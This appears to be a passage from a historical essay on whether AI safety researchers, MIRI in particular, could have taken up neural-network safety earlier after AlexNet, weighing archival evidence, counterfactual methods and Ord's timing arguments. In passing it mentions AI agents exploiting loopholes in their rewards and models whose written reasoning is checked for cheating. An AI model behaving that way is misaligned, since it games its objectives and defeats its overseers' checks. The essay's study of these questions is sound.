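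A donor might be convinced by AlexNet in January 2014, after other groups have reproduced it and extended it to object detection. If she takes six months to find a researcher, who works for a year and then waits six months for a journal to publish the result, the paper appears in January 2016. A donor persuaded by *Superintelligence* in July 2014 could fund a paper that also appears in January 2016 if her researcher is a little quicker.

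Juric and colleagues date the rise in papers to 2015, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh date it to 2016. Either date is therefore about what one would expect if people had responded to AlexNet in 2013 or 2014, or if AlexNet had never happened and the book had been a success. We can't tell which account is right from publication dates, but we might be able to from the dates on letters, job applications and research proposals.

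A delay can explain why a response is missing from the counts only if that response was already under way. If someone says that a 2016 project grew out of AlexNet, there should be some trace of it in 2014, such as a draft, a budget or a person learning the methods. Without this requirement, any later event could count as a slow response to any earlier one.

### Memoirs as evidence

People who were there could fill many of these gaps, and some have written accounts. But hindsight bias can distort their memories, as it did for the people who misremembered their forecasts about Nixon's trips within months. Someone describing 2012 today is looking back after more than a decade of deep learning's success.

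Selection adds to the problem. A researcher who moved into neural networks in 2013 out of worry and became a professor has a good story and readers for it, while one who made the same move for the same reason, failed to get a position and went into finance probably hasn't written a memoir. The surviving accounts will make early concern look wiser than it was, and perhaps rarer. Researchers may also be tempted to remember having been a lone voice, which exaggerates how completely everyone else ignored the danger.

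Memoirs are still useful if the historian trusts some parts more than others. A date of employment or a supervisor's name is easy to check and hard to misremember by much. Motives are harder to check and easier to misremember. The most useful thing in a memoir may be a pointer to a document, such as an email to a friend explaining a change of subject. Accounts written soon after an event are better than late ones, but they can still be unreliable. MIRI gave its verdict on the Puerto Rico meeting only six months afterward, but its staff had good reason to want the meeting to have been important.

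### What would show that nobody responded

A defender of the field could take this argument too far. If a defender can always say that the counts are crude, the conversations were private and the effects came late, then no evidence could ever show that a milestone was ignored. The claim that "there must have been an unmeasured response" would then be as empty as the claim that "nobody could have known".

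The remedy is to decide before searching where a response should have been recorded, and then to accept the result. An organisation that took AlexNet seriously in 2013 would probably have mentioned neural networks in its research plan, newsletter, workshop programme or correspondence with donors. Suppose each of these four sources had an independent 50% chance of recording a real response. If the organisation did respond, the chance that none of them would mention it is about 6%. Someone who initially thought a response was as likely as not, and then found no mention in any of the four, should also put the probability of a response at about 6%. If they had checked only one source and found nothing, the figure would be 33%.

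Records are rarely independent, since the same two or three people may have written both the plan and the newsletter. Finding nothing in four records is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation implies, though it is still evidence. The historian should also report how thoroughly she searched, because finding nothing after a week in an organisation's archive means more than finding nothing on its website.

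Some records would be stronger evidence that a milestone was ignored than the lack of a recorded response. For example, a funder might have turned down a proposal to study the safety of neural networks, or a researcher might have written in 2013 that AlexNet gave no reason to change plans. The researcher's statement would show that someone had discounted the result and that no change followed. A staff member's timesheet or a list of projects could show more reliably than either whether work had changed.

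The evidence so far supports the critics' specific charge that MIRI and its funders assigned no researcher to neural network safety before the end of 2014. Open Philanthropy describes a turn towards theory in 2013, AI Impacts describes an agenda with little emphasis on deep learning in 2014, and MIRI itself presented its machine learning programme as new in 2016. All three describe MIRI's main line of work, so they could have left out one person's side project or a month of reading. The same charge against the whole field is harder to sustain, because DeepMind's founders were working on neural networks and pressing for safety throughout. A single dated document from 2013 showing that MIRI assigned somebody to study neural networks would overturn the charge against MIRI.

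## How much earlier a response was possible

Even if MIRI assigned nobody to the safety of neural networks before the end of 2014, a critic still has to show that assigning someone would have achieved something. People often answer a different question, whether deep learning could have succeeded earlier. If neural networks could not have won an image contest much before 2012, AI researchers have a good excuse for neglecting them in 2005. But that doesn't excuse a safety organisation in 2013, which could read about AlexNet and build a copy on a desktop computer. Nor would proof that deep learning could have taken off in 1995 show that a few safety researchers could have done anything useful with it in 2013.

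### Why deep learning did not come sooner

Gwern argues that the breakthrough could not plausibly have come decades earlier, because researchers faced a catch-22. With the right techniques, they could have built impressive neural networks on supercomputers years before 2012, and the results would have justified more money. But they could find those techniques only by building many networks that failed, and nobody would lend them a supercomputer for that. They had to wait until computing was cheap enough for people with almost no funding to build those failed networks.

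In the meantime, other methods looked better. When computers are slow and data is scarce, a researcher can do well by building knowledge into a program, such as which edges and corners to look for. A neural network has to learn these from examples, so it does worse at first, even if it would do far better with a thousand times as many examples. Nobody could run the larger comparison, so funders backed the rival methods. Neural networks then had a poor record, which made any forecast based on future computers sound like wishful thinking. Gwern thinks this changed only when researchers could both experiment quickly and set records with a single graphics chip.

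Gwern considers several changes to this history and thinks none would have made much difference. Someone else would have pointed out the problems with early neural networks if Marvin Minsky, whom people often blame for halting the research, had not co-written his critical book on them in 1969. Backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error, could have appeared in the 1950s, but there would have been little to use it on. Researchers tried residual connections, which let signals skip layers, in the 1980s, but the idea had no effect until other researchers reinvented it in 2015.

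In 2022 Karpathy came close to testing this argument when he rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip code digits. The network had 9,760 parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Training it on 7,291 images took three days on LeCun's workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original misread 102 of 2,007 test digits and Karpathy's copy misread 82, though he had to use similar digits because the original set seems to be lost. He then added techniques that became standard after 1989, without enlarging the network or its training set, and the errors fell to 32. Training took nearly four times as long, which would have meant almost 12 days in 1989.

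Better techniques would therefore have run on the computers of 1989 and removed about 60% of the errors, but Karpathy already knew which techniques to try. At three days per attempt, a researcher with one workstation could have made about 120 attempts in a year. Karpathy's laptop could make as many in about three hours. He also noted that some later inventions, including residual connections, matter mainly in much larger networks. Someone who tried them in the 1980s would have seen little benefit and had good reason to drop them. Karpathy concluded that he would soon have needed a bigger computer to go further.

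Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, gives much of the credit for AlexNet to thousands of engineers who never worked on it. They made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and built the image search engine and the online labour market that ImageNet relied on for its labels. He calls the Toronto team's work the "final assembly". He couldn't think of any single thing anyone could have done to make AlexNet happen ten years earlier. Someone replied with the example of James Watt, whose improved steam engine leaked until John Wilkinson adapted a method of boring cannon to make its cylinders.

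### What a determined funder could have done

Still, a rich believer might have escaped the catch-22. Gwern estimates that the computer that trained AlexNet cost about $1,500. If the price of computing halves every two years, a funder willing to pay 100 times as much could have bought the same power about 13 years earlier (6.6 halvings). A few machines at $150,000 each would have been enough to run many failed experiments. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, has said that once researchers had the data and the computing power, they also needed the conviction that combining them would work. A funder in 1998 had some grounds for that conviction in Moravec's published arithmetic.

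Thirteen years is too high an estimate, however. Graphics chips were unusually good value, but they became fairly easy to use for other kinds of calculation only in about 2007. The funder would also have had to pay people to label a million photographs without knowing whether a million was enough. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where ImageNet hired people for this work, opened in 2005. A gain of three to five years seems possible, which would put the breakthrough between 2007 and 2009. This is a guess, but it is consistent with Gwern's argument, which rules out a gain of decades.

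Gwern also wrote the argument knowing the outcome, and it makes the date of the breakthrough look inevitable. It would have fit a breakthrough in 2008 or 2016 almost as well, so it explains why deep learning didn't succeed in 1975 much better than it explains why it succeeded in 2012.

If Gwern is broadly right, most people who looked away from neural networks before 2012 deserve little blame, since no experiment they could afford would have proved them wrong. They had also heard the case for optimism before. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes a 1989 article that credited a revival of neural networks to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning methods. People give much the same explanation for 2012. Anyone who believed that explanation in 1989 and then watched the revival fade had reason to be wary of it in 2010.

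The excuse is weaker for large funders, who could have afforded the failures. It is also weaker for anyone who was sure that neural networks would never work, because nobody had tested them at the size that mattered. It no longer applies after AlexNet, when anyone could check the result cheaply.

### How historians test a counterfactual

After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, the agency asked a team of experts how it might have caught him sooner. They imagined procedures the CIA could have had in place, and used what they knew about Ames and his handlers to judge which would have exposed him. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000), a review of how historians and political scientists use counterfactuals, gives this as an example of one that rests on evidence. A critic of AI safety asks the same sort of question.

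In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, editors of a book on counterfactuals in world politics, proposed six tests for counterfactual arguments. A historian should say exactly what she is changing and what she thinks would follow. Her assumptions should be consistent with one another and with the change, and she should alter as few well-established facts as possible. The links between the change and its effects should fit accepted theory and known statistics, and should imply something she can check against other evidence.

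Lebow doubts that history has enough accepted theory for some of these tests, and adds others. One is to count the steps a counterfactual requires. He imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and develops a style that holds back romanticism and then nationalism, which prevents the world wars and the Holocaust. Even if each of five steps had a 50% chance, all five together would have only about a 3% chance. Another test is to look for side effects of the imagined change. If Richard Nixon had been president during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and Cuba might then not have had a communist government to accept the missiles.

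A historian who imagines an earlier response can also mistakenly measure the effects of whatever would have caused it, instead of the effects of the response itself. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), Virmajoki eats oatmeal for breakfast and would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. Someone might object that the most likely reason for having no oatmeal is that nobody went shopping, in which case there would be no bread either. That is true, but it is about the effects of not shopping. Similarly, the most likely reason for safety researchers to take up neural networks in 2013 might be an earlier edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a historian who imagines that would be measuring the effects of the book.

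### Ten people in early 2013

Suppose ten people already worried about advanced AI had started working full time on the safety of neural networks in February 2013, with everything before then unchanged. The claim to test is that they would have produced useful safety research well before 2016, when MIRI announced its machine learning programme and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out.

Ten people would have been a large part of a field that probably had fewer than 30. Two or three plausible recruits are easier to name. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei met MIRI's leaders in October 2013. MIRI (2014) lists Steinhardt as a graduate student in computer science and Amodei as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, both at Stanford. A third is the student from The Real AI who went to Montreal that year, partly out of worry about extinction. Moving these three to neural network safety would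 have changed little about 2013. The other seven would have had to be theorists who retrained or people nobody has identified.

A counterfactual is also more believable if someone at the time considered the option. Lebow criticizes the historian Niall Ferguson's counterfactual in which Germany enlarged its army in 1913, because the German chancellor never seriously considered doing so. The version with three people meets this standard better, since one of them moved into deep learning and the other two were already questioning MIRI's strategy.

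People who wanted to respond earlier might have found it hard to recruit others. MIRI (2014) summarises a January 2014 conversation in which Steinhardt suggested that cultural and communication differences were perhaps a bigger obstacle to engaging other researchers than the difficulty of MIRI's arguments. To engage them, he would have talked about badly engineered systems and people's growing reliance on autonomous machines. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, had already drafted an article along these lines, but said that some people weren't excited by the approach. So an argument that might have appealed to machine learning researchers existed by early 2014.

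Money would have been a serious problem for ten people but not for three. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, ten would have cost $1 million, more than half of what AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent in 2014. Three would have cost about 17% of that spending, or less if their universities paid them. Ten computers like the one that trained AlexNet would have added only about $15,000.

Ordinary science funding might also have helped. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei, by then at OpenAI, says that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems, and that people can do it the same way as other machine learning research. If that was already true in 2013, an ordinary research grant could have paid for some of the work. But he was speaking four years later, when researchers had far more capable systems to study.

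Historians can test some of these assumptions. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that they write down what they expect unseen documents to show, and how confident they are, before anyone opens the archive. For example, a historian who thinks money was the obstacle should predict that MIRI's 2013 letters to donors, if they ever become public, will mention a neural network project it couldn't afford, while one who thinks MIRI wasn't interested should predict that they won't.

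### What they could have studied

Two results from late 2013 show that some safety research on neural networks was already feasible. Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt AlexNet and traced activity inside the network back to the parts of a photograph that caused it. The resulting pictures revealed flaws in AlexNet's early layers, which Zeiler and Fergus fixed by making the network process smaller patches, closer together. They also slid a grey square across a photograph to see where it lowered the network's score for the right label. If covering the dog lowers the score for "dog" and covering the grass doesn't, the network is probably responding to the dog. Studying what a network has learned has since become a major branch of AI safety.

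In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, including Sutskever, described adversarial examples in "Intriguing properties of neural networks". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, and found changes too slight for a person to notice. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different examples. A network could therefore do very well on a standard test and still fail badly on inputs that looked the same to a person. This is an important lesson for safety, and researchers needed nothing more advanced than a network like AlexNet to learn it.

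These results show that there was something to study in 2013. But machine learning researchers produced both that year without the ten extra people, who might have brought them forward by only a few months. The visualisations also made the network more accurate. If the ten had done similar work, they might have sped up deep learning and lost some of the time they were trying to gain.

Safety researchers in 2013 could have imagined many of the methods they used later, but they couldn't have tested them because the necessary systems didn't exist yet. DeepMind first described a deep network that learned to play Atari games in December 2013, and in 2015 it released code that others could use. Until then, outsiders had few deep learning agents in which to study problems such as agents exploiting loopholes in their rewards. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used training algorithms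 from 2015 and 2016 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with people choosing the better of two short clips about 900 times. Teaching a language model to follow instructions in a similar way required a model that could write fluently, and checking a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating required one that reasoned in writing.

### How many years they might have gained

The estimate in the table assumes that the group starts in February 2013, needs 6 to 12 months to learn the methods, and then takes another year to write a research agenda. It also assumes that experiments on agents take 12 to 18 months from the time when outsiders could get usable code. This is more careful than counting from the ImageNet contest in October 2012 to MIRI's announcement in May 2016, which a critic could do to say that the field lost more than three and a half years.

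| Work | When it appeared | When the group might have finished | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualisation and adversarial examples | November and December 2013 | August 2013 to February 2014 | 0 to 4 months |
| A research agenda like "Concrete Problems" | June 2016 | August 2014 to February 2015 | 16 to 22 months |
| Training an agent from human judgements | June 2017 | February to August 2016 | 10 to 16 months |
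| Training language models to follow instructions | After GPT-2, in 2019 | Not before GPT-2 | Little or none |

The gain ranges from nothing to just under two years, and is about one year for the experiments on agents. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. For instance, if the group had needed two years instead of one to write its agenda, it would have gained only 4 to 10 months.

The table also assumes that the group succeeds. Suppose there is a 60% chance of finding the people, then a 70% chance that their funding lasts, a 60% chance that they produce something useful and a 50% chance that others take it up. The chance of all four is about 13%, so a gain of 18 months would be worth a little over two months on average. But Lebow warns that almost any detailed chain of events looks improbable once you multiply the probabilities of its steps. There were other routes to useful work,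 such as a single student with a good idea, and a historian estimating the chance that at least one route would have succeeded has to include those too.

The effect might also have faded. Lebow cites historians who think the Spanish Armada could well have led to the conquest of England in 1588, but that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon. Similarly, technology companies might have hired most of the ten by 2016 and put them to work on products.

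Some supposed turning points may not have mattered much. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) sets out the views of four schools of American experts on China and estimates how their forecasts would change if history had gone differently. The most worried school wanted Taiwan to spend more on its defence. But if Taiwan had done so, the school's estimate of the chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years would have fallen only from 39% to 32%. These figures are the researchers' reading of what the experts believe, so they can't show what would have happened. Still, a critic of AI safety could ask herself how much lower she would put the danger from AI today if the ten had started in 2013. If her answer is "hardly at all", the field's failure to find them did little harm.

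### Whether earlier work would have been worth more

An early start is a gain only if work done early is worth at least as much as the same work done later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that distant dangers are hard to see clearly, a problem he calls nearsightedness. A person who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord wouldn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he would blame her for needlessly exposing herself to bad luck.

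Ord thinks that several other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Correcting a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens. Skills last, so people who learn them sooner benefit for longer, and an hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of other people's work later. Some research also can't start until earlier research is finished. He was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

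The ten people would have done some of each. They could have spent two years defending image networks against adversarial examples and found that little of it applied to language models, the waste Ord had in mind. But they would also have learned to train neural networks, and could have told the rest of the field how such systems fail. They might have made safety respectable among machine learning researchers before Bostrom's book did. Ord allows for early technical research when it serves purposes like these.

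He guessed that specific research done now might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times the value. Taking a tenth and ten as exact, suppose that the group spends a share *x* of its time on skills, recruitment and direction, and the rest on specific research. Its work is worth more in 2013 than later if

0.1(1 − *x*) + 10*x* > 1

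which means that *x* has to be above about 9%, or roughly one month in eleven. Learning the methods would take up more than that. Ord's numbers are only rough guesses, but on these figures the case for starting in 2013 depends far more on what the ten would have learned and whom they would have recruited than on their first results.

A small early increase in staff could have grown into a much larger one. Judging by the 2025 list of safety organisations, technical staff grew by about 28% a year after 2015. If ten extra people in 2013 had led to growth at that rate, the field would have had about 56 more people by 2020 (10 × 1.28⁷). This assumes the ten were new to the field. If MIRI had instead moved existing staff from theory to neural networks, it would have gained new skills but no extra people, and done less theory.

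The answer also depends on how much time people thought they had. Ord used a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he advised the field to spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and to leave most of the research on specific risks until later. It would be hindsight bias to blame him for relying on the survey because those dates now look late. If he had expected powerful AI within ten or fifteen years, nearsightedness would have mattered less, and there would have been less time for research that has to be done in sequence.

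Nobody knew in 2013 which was right. *Broad Timelines*, a later essay by Ord, argues that people should plan for such uncertainty collectively, with a mixed portfolio of work, rather than wait for it to resolve. By that reasoning, the field in 2013 had good reason to move two or three people to neural networks, but little reason to move ten. Moving two or three would have taken little away from other work, and they could have taught the others if deep learning kept improving.
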